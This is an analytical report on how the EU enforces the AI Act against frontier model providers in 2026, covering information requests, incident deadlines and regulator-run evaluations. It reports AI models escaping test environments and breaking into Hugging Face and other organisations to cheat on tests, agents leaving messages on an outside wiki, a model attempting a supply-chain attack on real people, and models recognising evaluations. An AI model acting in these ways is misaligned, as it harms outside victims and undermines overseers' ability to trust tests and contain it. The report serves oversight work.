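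The Code helps the enforcer somewhat. When signatories rely on a particular method to meet a commitment, they must record why they chose it, and a major improvement in testing methods is one of the grounds for updating the Model Report. An engineer can therefore start from the reasons the company gave in April and ask why they still held in May. But she needs to know the research well enough to notice the new paper. In a statement about the final text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs warned that following the frontier was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, because its staff were constantly meeting urgent deadlines. The Commission's 2026 call for forecasters may partly address this.

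Acceptable risk is a harder problem. Suppose a company's only tier for cyberattacks is a model that can shut down a national power grid without human help. The company meets the formal requirements for tiers because the tier describes a capability, the company can measure that capability, and its model hasn't reached it. But a model that helps a criminal gang attack hospitals would also fall below that tier.

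An official can object that the tier isn't "appropriate" and that the company hasn't shown how using it keeps the risk acceptable. She would be right on both points, but to win the argument she would probably have to say how much help to the gang is too much, and neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure. Her best evidence is likely to be other companies' frameworks. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy from every signatory that provides such models, so it can see whether one company tolerates far more than the rest.

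Comparing companies with each other stops working if they are all lax. Somebody at the Commission then has to decide how much risk Europeans should bear for the sake of a useful product. An engineer can estimate the risk, but training in computer science doesn't qualify anyone to make that decision alone.

### Too soft or too heavy

Critics have complained both that companies had too much influence over the Code and that it asks too much of them.

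Providers had good access to the chairs, with their own workshops in addition to the working groups open to around 1,000 participants. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society organisations only in the last round. Some changes between drafts also suited companies. Besides the changes to the numerical targets, the list of risks that every company must consider shrank from six to four, losing large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The second draft required companies to meet a security level defined by RAND, while the final version lets them define their own security goal.

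None of this shows who caused the changes, and some are smaller than they look. A company's security goal must still cover well-funded criminals and insiders, much like the RAND level. Discrimination is still one of the examples companies must draw on when they look for further risks. The final copyright chapter became stricter, replacing several "best efforts" clauses with unqualified commitments, the law firm Freshfields found. Industry was also divided. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It objected that the chairs had begun to discourage the sharing of evaluations and had severely weakened transparency, and it thought that some requirements for open-source models without systemic risk were redundant.

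The claim that companies still define their own safety criteria is stronger, because it follows from the text. Martino Lena argues that many of a company's supposedly technical choices are value judgements. Examples include how to count refusals and OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though monitoring the model's reasoning had become less reliable. Better science would not settle how much loss of reliability is acceptable. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Companies could still decide as they liked, but they would have to mark each decision and the principle behind it.

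The AI Office already gets much of this. The Model Report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and a description of how the company decided to proceed. The Office can question all of it. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public can't do the same. The reports are also hard to compare when every company describes its decisions in its own way. The proposed list would help with both problems, though an official still couldn't tell from it which decisions were wrong.

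The United States government, among others, made the opposite complaint. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that when the Commission confirmed the Code, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The chapter does require a lot of work, including running weeks of tests, bringing in outside evaluators, reporting regularly and naming executives responsible for risk.

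In their statement on the final text, the chairs answered that they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. Smaller companies may also give less detail in their reports, and a company can skip parts of the process for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. This is a good answer for OpenAI or Google, which can afford the work and had been testing for dangerous capabilities anyway. It is less convincing for a modest-sized company whose model crosses the compute threshold. The chairs seem to have agreed, because they urged the Commission to ensure the rules covered only the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could be above the threshold within a few years.

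The two complaints are compatible. A company can spend months documenting an assessment whose most important standard it set itself. Officials who are able and willing to challenge that standard could fix this, but more paperwork wouldn't.

### Who signed and what signing changes

Euronews reported that about 26 companies were on the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A later list from the European Commission has 21, including Anthropic, Mistral AI, IBM and Aleph Alpha. Many of them are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety and security chapter.

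Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign. DeepSeek isn't on the list either. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. A company can sign at any time.

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal that a company intends to follow the Code. In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company keeps its commitments. The AI Office can then check, for example, whether a report contains the five samples before it argues about what Article 55 requires. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently.

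Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. According to Christoph, companies that don't sign the Code will have to give more detailed answers. But the AI Office's specialists still have to judge Meta's evidence against the same Article 55, without an agreed format or a promised set of tests. If the Office has too few engineers for this work, the threat of closer scrutiny is much weaker.

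In 2026 the Commission used the same method for a second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. It sets out how companies can meet the Act's rules on labelling deepfakes and putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated material. More than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That is many more than signed the 2025 Code, probably because far more organisations produce or publish AI-generated content than train large models. Technical staff will have different things to check under the second code, such as whether a mark survives when somebody crops or compresses an image.

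## Demanding information and handling incidents

A request for information is a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers from a provider. The Commission makes these requests under Article 91 of the AI Act and sets the deadline. The AI Office can ask the same questions in an informal dialogue and may well receive the same documents, but a misleading answer to a formal request can by itself lead to a fine.

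A request for information doesn't mean the Commission has opened a case. The rules for opening one are in an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission may use its powers over model providers before it opens the proceedings that can end in a fine. A headline about the EU "investigating" an AI company may therefore refer only to a letter with questions.

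### Simple requests and binding decisions

EU law on competition and digital services lets the Commission request information in two ways. A company may ignore a simple request without penalty, but it may not answer falsely. If the Commission demands the information by a binding decision, the company must reply.

The Commission seems to have brought this practice to the AI Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these first requests were titled "Simple request for information". If a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

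| What the provider does | After a simple request | After a binding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reply | The Commission can issue a binding demand | Risks a fine |
| Sends a false, incomplete or misleading reply | Risks a fine | Risks a fine |
| Highest possible fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

The Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 describes only one kind of request (Article 91) and lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine (Article 101). Read literally, this would let the Commission fine a provider for ignoring the first letter. The gentler sequence, in which ignoring the first letter does not lead directly to a fine, is probably easier to defend in court.

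A company's lawyers may answer a request for information on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for any mistakes. The lawyers therefore have good reason to talk to whoever ran the tests before signing anything.

The Scientific Panel can also initiate a request for information. One third of its members must authorise this, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission may then ask the provider for the information if the panel needs it for its work and the request is proportionate.

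### The first requests, August 2026

Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Other dates in the press mostly refer to later announcements of the same requests. In an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Reports from October concern separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

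The number of recipients is less clear. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives more than 30 as the total number of recipients. Both could be right if almost every recipient got the copyright questions, but Euractiv had spoken to Virkkunen herself. The Commission does not appear to have said how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

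Mätzler concluded from the requests that the AI Office expected every provider to have checked whether its model was general-purpose and whether it carried systemic risk, written the required documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to meet the same duties. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

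The Commission asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how companies protect their models, both physically and against cyberattacks, from theft by people or an AI. It also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

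Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, notes that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Receiving a request in August was therefore weak evidence that a company had done anything wrong. The approach sensibly rewards companies for talking to the regulator, but it may also have spared developers of some of the most capable models any formal questions until October.

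### Writing the question and judging the reply

The AI Office hasn't published its questions, so this example is invented. Suppose the office wants to know whether a company's models have ever escaped a test environment, and it first drafts the question as "Does the company test its models in a secure environment?" The company could truthfully answer yes and describe its firewall at length without disclosing whether a model had ever escaped.

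An engineer on the case team starts by defining the event. She asks about every occasion since 1 January on which a model in training or testing connected to a computer or used a password that the people running the test had not authorised. The company can't leave out an episode by calling it an "anomaly". For each episode, she asks for the model version, when the episode began, when and how somebody noticed it, and whose computers the model reached. If the company reports no episodes, it must explain how it searched for them.

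She also asks how many tests the company ran and what share of them it monitored. Without those two numbers, a short list of escapes could mean either good containment or poor monitoring.

The lawyer will try to shorten the request. The Commission may demand additional information only if it is necessary for assessing compliance, so the engineer has to explain how she would use each answer. A request for "all logs from all tests" would fail that standard, and would also let the company hide the few records that show a problem among several million harmless ones. It would be better to request a summary of every escape and the full logs of a random sample of tests.

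The company replies that it ran 50,000 tests, monitored 10,000 of them and found two escapes. If the monitored tests were typical, the best estimate for all 50,000 is ten escapes. If the company chose to monitor its riskiest tests, the total is probably lower. The engineer therefore has to find out how the company chose which tests to monitor before she can estimate the total.

A reply of "none" needs the same care. Suppose the company reviewed 300 randomly chosen tests and found no escapes. If 1% of its tests had contained one, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The review is decent evidence that the rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 500 escapes in 50,000 tests.

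Next she compares the reply with evidence the company doesn't control, such as the records of an organisation whose systems a model entered. She also checks how long each escape went unnoticed. If a company describes its monitoring as continuous but took nine days to discover an intrusion, the delay is better evidence of how well the monitoring works. A statement such as "we found no evidence of access to customer data" may only mean that nobody kept the records that would have shown it.

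Precise wording also makes it easier to penalise a bad answer. If the company leaves an escape out of its reply to the first draft, it can say it understood the question differently. The same omission in a reply to the second draft makes the answer incomplete, and the Commission then has to show only that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They did it to cheat on the test they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

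In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, examined the OpenAI case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. An AI regulator could check the first explanation from a description of the test environment, but to investigate the second it would need to know how the company trained the models and what they did in many other tests.

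It isn't entirely clear how the EU found out about the break-in. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes a complaint from Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. He said the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But according to a headline linked by Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post.

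On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had left messages on a wiki in Graz, Austria, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, according to Cornelißen. On 11 September researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The same day a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

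By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). That day Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel to discuss the incidents, and she said that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)). Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October. According to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

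In her speeches that week, Virkkunen listed security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, much the same topics as in August, but she did not say exactly what the two companies had to answer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she was describing the first requests to providers of the most advanced models and did not name OpenAI or Anthropic in her Dublin speech. The security questions did cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of, which fits the summer's events.

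The European Commission gave a clearer account in November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. The panel had contributed questions since its October meeting, probably for a later round, because the first demands were already public on the day it met. Uuk summarises an article by the news outlet Rapporteur, which said the Commission had asked both companies for additional information, including about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

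Asking for every instance was a good choice because it keeps a company from confining its answer to the incident that made the news. The formal requests may also have had a legal purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the rule that the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information gathered "pursuant to Article 91" is insufficient. Documents that a company sends voluntarily arguably don't count, so a formal request puts the AI Office in a stronger position if it later wants to test these models on that ground.

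### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission may investigate the incidents at all. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts the model on the market or into service.
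2. These models were still in testing when they got out.
3. An escape doesn't put a model on the market or into service.
4. The Act therefore didn't apply to what happened.

The first premise accurately describes Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before that point. The same paragraph makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that exception fits this case badly, even though the agent was loose on the internet. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI meant to try out its models on Hugging Face's servers.

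The second premise is a question of fact. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. But Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, later development belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so testing an update to a model already on sale may not count as testing "before" release. Answering the question may therefore take an engineer as well as sales records, because somebody would have to judge whether the version that escaped was a new model or a new version of an old one.

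The Commission disagrees most directly with the third premise. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping.

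The Act's wording favours Scannell here. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The official's phrase about an effect on the market is closer to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market, but that definition determines which risks count, not when the Act begins to apply. The virus comparison is a good argument for giving a regulator this power, but a much weaker one for the claim that Parliament and the Council have already done so.

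Even so, the conclusion applies only to the escape. Both companies also sell advanced models in the EU, and Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. How a company contains its models during tests is evidence of how it manages those risks. Scannell could reply that "development" means only the development of models that the Act already covers. But if the model that escaped later goes on sale, the company will have to show that it assessed the risks properly, and the Commission could hardly check this without asking about the escape.

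The requests for information therefore seem to have a stronger legal basis than a fine for the break-in would. The Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August, the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and EU law generally doesn't allow retroactive penalties. That would not prevent a fine for a misleading answer given in October, provided the request was lawful. Activities that Article 2(8) excludes must still comply with other EU law, but the AI Office doesn't enforce the laws against hacking.

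### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds deadlines in days, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
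| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. New York's law sets a single limit of 72 hours. A provider that hasn't signed the Code has only the Act's wording to follow, so the AI Office would have to argue about what counts as an "undue" delay.

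The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have to be reported within five days. OpenAI could still argue that the reporting duty did not cover a model in testing, and that argument would again depend on Article 2.

The wiki in Graz is a less obvious case. Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI's report arrived. Cornelißen cites a report by The Next Web that the company's leaders had known for weeks before they confirmed the incident publicly. Only a serious incident has a reporting deadline, though, and leaving messages on somebody else's wiki may not have seriously harmed anyone, in which case OpenAI reported more than it had to. To decide whether the incident was serious, an engineer would want to know whether the agents changed or deleted anything, what else they could have reached, and what they were using the messages for.

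Regnier also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. Judging those measures is technical work too. If a company responds by blocking the wiki, the agents may find another place to leave messages, so the engineer should ask what the company changed in the agents' training or permissions, or in its own monitoring.

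### Complaints and whistleblowers

A regulator that depends on companies to report their own failures will miss some. In October, the Scientific Panel's experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. The European Commission announced that the AI Office had opened three channels besides company reports when enforcement began in August.

Anyone can use the Complaint Tool to complain about providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Companies that build on somebody else's model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel, for example over missing documentation or poor cybersecurity. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. The Whistleblower Tool lets people who work with providers of models or systems report possible violations securely.

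None of these channels is clearly meant for an organisation that an escaped model has attacked, unless it also builds products on the provider's models. It can presumably write to the AI Office, but a form for victims would be useful because their records are among the few pieces of evidence that the provider doesn't control.

Whistleblowers matter most for incidents during testing, which outsiders may never notice. The AI Office has promised to keep their information confidential, and keeping that promise takes some technical skill. Suppose an employee reports that a model escaped from a test on the night of 3 June, when four people were working. If the AI Office asks the company about that date, it may expose the employee. It would do better to ask for every escape since January and check whether the list includes the one on 3 June.

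### Results by December 2026

After four months, the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details about their incidents. It had also confirmed at least one incident report. It does not appear to have opened formal proceedings, fined anyone, restricted a model or announced a finding that any model provider broke the Act. It is not known whether the questions led any company to change how it tests its models.

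According to Uuk, the civil society groups whose open letter called for checks on compute figures also urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them.

Four months isn't very long for a case of this kind, though. The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, outside technical experts hired by the provider can normally inspect the documents in the Commission's file, including confidential ones that the provider may not see. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each step it takes in an investigation interrupts that period.

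If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, such as stopping a company from offering a model, before it opens proceedings. It would still need a preliminary finding that the company had infringed the Act, so after an escape during testing it would first have to take a position on Article 2.

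## Testing models as an enforcement power

Even a complete answer to a request for information is only the company's own account of its model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can check that account by testing the model or having outside experts test it.

An enforcement evaluation is a model evaluation that a regulator runs or commissions to support a decision that binds the provider. It may use the same exercises as a research evaluation, but its result has to withstand different critics.

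| | Evaluation to learn something | Evaluation to support a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand |
| Method | Testers can change it as they go | Testers fix it in advance and record every change |
| Repetition | One surprising run can be worth publishing | Another team should be able to get the same result |
| Secrets | Testers usually want to publish | Testers must protect the company's secrets and their own test questions |
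| Toughest critic | Other researchers | The provider's experts, then a court |

EU judges would review a regulator's tests without rerunning them. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it covers everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion. The Court would probably review a model evaluation in much the same way. If a team ran a test five times and reported only the worst two results, its evidence would be open to challenge as incomplete, even if both results were accurate.

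Repeating tests matters because a language model's results vary between runs. Suppose a provider reports that its model solved 11 of 60 hacking exercises, and the AI Office runs the same exercises once and gets 16. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A researcher might simply note the discrepancy, but an official who accused the company of under-reporting on that evidence would probably lose. If both sides had run every exercise ten times and got the same proportions, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. The company would then have to explain the difference, which could still have an innocent cause, such as the two sides giving the model different tools.

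### When the AI Office may test a model

The Office may test for compliance only when the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, so it needs a record of what it asked for and what the reply left out. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk. Article 92 does not require an inadequate answer first in this case, so an engineer worried about a new model's hacking capabilities could begin with a test even if the company had answered every question.

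A "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel can trigger an investigation. Under Article 90, the panel may send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Office may decide not to act on an alert, and it can also open an investigation without one.

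After consulting the AI Board, the Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. If it still wants access, the Commission sends a request that states the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines. The wording of the purpose matters because, if the request mentions only cyberattacks, the company can reasonably object when the testers ask about manipulation.

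No Article 92 evaluation appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026. Cornelißen reported that a Commission spokesperson mentioned model evaluations in September as one of the Commission's options, but the spokesperson did not announce one. The Commission could have begun an evaluation without publicizing it, although the Board's representatives from 27 member states would have heard about it.

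### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while somebody is using it. The Commission may demand every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and more if necessary, as long as the access is appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

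A tester using an ordinary programming interface can only send the model questions and read its answers. With the weights and suitable software, she can also see which internal signals are active before the model answers, and switch some off to see what changes.

The decision may also set minimum speeds, because slow access could ruin an evaluation. Suppose the AI Office wants 600 attempts at hacking exercises, and each attempt takes two million tokens. The tests would take just under three days at 5,000 tokens a second, but ten weeks at 200, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The regulation already prohibits technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, but a specific minimum speed is much easier to enforce than that general prohibition.

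More controversially, the Commission may require the company to switch off logs that would track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A company that could read the test questions in its logs could train its next model to pass the test. But a company also uses logs to notice when somebody is stealing its weights, and they would let it check later whether the testers had made a mistake.

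CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, commented on the draft regulation in April 2026 and asked for stronger rights of defence, better protection of the models' integrity and security, and more legal certainty. Its security concern is reasonable, because each person with access to a model's weights, including an official, gives thieves another possible way to reach them. The Commission could deal with the logs by keeping its own complete record and disclosing it to the defence if it brings a case.

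The EU also considered physical inspections while negotiating the Omnibus. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described a Council draft from early 2026 that would give AI Office inspectors access to premises, documents, employees and data, much as in competition cases. But the draft also let the Office choose whether to open an investigation when it had a reasonable suspicion, which an earlier version had required it to do.

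The draft's inspection powers concerned certain AI systems, though. The European Commission's consolidated text marks no Omnibus changes to Article 92, which provides for access to models but doesn't mention premises. An engineer testing a model may be able to demand a connection to the company's servers, but she probably can't use Article 92 to enter its offices. Inspections would help less with the leading American developers, because EU officials can't search a building in San Francisco on their own authority.

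### Showing the tests to the defence

A provider can't properly respond to a test result without seeing how the testers got it. Under the European Commission's regulation, the provider receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. Only its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file. The Commission doesn't disclose its own internal documents or those of the Scientific Panel, but it would be unwise to treat raw test runs as internal documents, since the score means little without them.

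This is a problem for whoever designs the test, because good test questions are expensive and lose most of their value once a developer knows them. The company's outside experts must not pass on what they have read. If one of them joins the company or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents and will keep the contents confidential. But these rules cannot make an expert forget the questions. The AI Office would do well to keep a second set and assume that it cannot reuse any set it has used in a case.

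The company's written reply to the findings may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that serve purely as evidence. Most of the technical argument will therefore end up in the annexes, so the case team needs someone who can understand them.

### Borrowed expertise

When the Commission wants outside experts to run an evaluation, it can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, draw on a standing list set up through an open call, or hire experts through public procurement. The panel's rules, published by EUR-Lex, call for members to be paid adequately for work the AI Office requests and to be independent of all AI providers. Panel members are probably most useful in an evaluation for difficult questions about method, because few professors can spend three months running hacking exercises.

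The Lead Scientific Adviser's role includes testing and model evaluation, according to the University of Oxford, so the adviser could usefully review a test plan before anyone asks a company for access. A poorly chosen comparison is easy to fix at that stage, but after the preliminary findings it could cause the case to fail.

The Commission sought contractors for more routine work. Its 2025 tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, was worth about €9 million and had six lots. Five covered different kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software to run evaluations of AI agents. The division makes sense because someone who can judge a biology exercise may not be able to assess manipulation, while every team needs software that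 can run the same test hundreds of times.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. Its specialists could help judge whether a software flaw that a model found would matter in a hospital or a power company. Article 92 gives ENISA no power to demand access to models, so it must get access through the Commission or with the AI company's consent.

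### In-house testers or contractors

The first argument for contractors is that evaluations cover a wide range of subjects. Cyberattack and biological weapons evaluations need different people, and the AI Office may need each group for only a few months at a time. A firm that tests models for many clients also has its software ready and sees new models often, whereas an official could go a year without running a serious test.

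Hiring contractors also protects the regulator somewhat against resignations. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) quotes Chris Canal, head of EquiStamp, an evaluation firm that has worked with the EU and UK governments. He said that British officials had several times left for good jobs at OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. Canal sells evaluations, so he benefits if governments believe they can't keep their own testers, but the problem he describes is real. Contractors can also lose their best people to OpenAI.

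Independence rules make it harder to use contractors. When the European Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources, and whether the expert has tested models for the Commission before. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, but the firms with the most experience of frontier models often gained it by working for the companies that make them. Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess such models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

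A provider can object to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. A weaker objection could still help the provider argue in court later that the evaluation was biased.

These problems are less severe for in-house testers, who also bring what they learned from one company's model to the next. They know why the case team needs a particular result. A contractor hired to run 60 exercises will run them all, even if the first ten show that the other 50 will measure the wrong thing.

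Officials should probably write the test plan, watch at least some of the runs and interpret the results, while contractors supply exercises, software and rare expertise. This requires fewer staff than doing everything in-house, but those staff must be able to build such a test themselves, or they won't notice when a contractor has built a poor one. An office that outsourced all its testing would soon have trouble hiring people with that ability, because most good evaluators want to do some testing themselves.

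### Asking for Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that attackers could use AI to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, and European bodies wanted access to the model. Providers already had a duty to assess systemic risks, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

The European Parliament's internal market committee debated the model on 6 May. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, two political groups regretted that Anthropic had refused to take part. Lucilla Sioli pointed to the powers the Commission would gain on 2 August. Hans de Vries of ENISA expected many organisations to face more attacks, but thought such models could also help businesses fix their flaws.

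By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access, as Pisonero Hernández reported. The access was useful to ENISA even with no legal case to prove, because a cybersecurity agency that learns which software a model can break can warn the people who run it.

ENISA's results would have been weaker evidence against Anthropic, and risky to build a case on alone, because a company that grants access voluntarily can choose the version, limit the number of attempts, watch what the testers do, and restrict how they use the findings. If ENISA had found something alarming, the AI Office could have cited it as a reason to open its own evaluation in August, with access on the Commission's terms.

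Even with its powers under Article 92, the Commission needs time to consult the Board, write a request and wait for the deadline. It also has to show that the Act covers the model. A company that supplies a model to even a few business customers in the EU has probably placed it on the market. If the company uses the model only internally, the Commission has to contend with the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release.

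The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, can test models before release because it relies on companies' cooperation, but a company can also refuse. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1. AISI did get a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Early access is more useful for preventing harm than a legal right to test a model that customers are already using, as long as the company keeps granting it.

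### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in that pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has an opportunity to do otherwise. If the model suspects it is being evaluated, its good behaviour may be weak evidence of how it behaves with real customers.

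Suppose a company defends its model with 100 test runs in which it never misbehaved. Normally this would be decent evidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 3% of similar situations. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96 of the runs, and only the other four count. A model that misbehaved half the time would have a 6% chance of behaving well in all four. Even those four runs are doubtful, since the model may have recognised the test without writing that down.

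Throwing out all 96 runs would be too harsh, though, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the degree to which it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A regulator needs to know about invariance, but the 96% figure measures only awareness.

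Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a reviewer using tools that read the model's internal signals connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. An investigator has more need to know whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, than to know the exact percentage, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of either.

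If a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour is much stronger evidence than good behaviour, though the company might argue that the model only attacked somebody because it thought the victim was simulated. AISI saw this first-hand in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. It used a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or components that the victims rely on.

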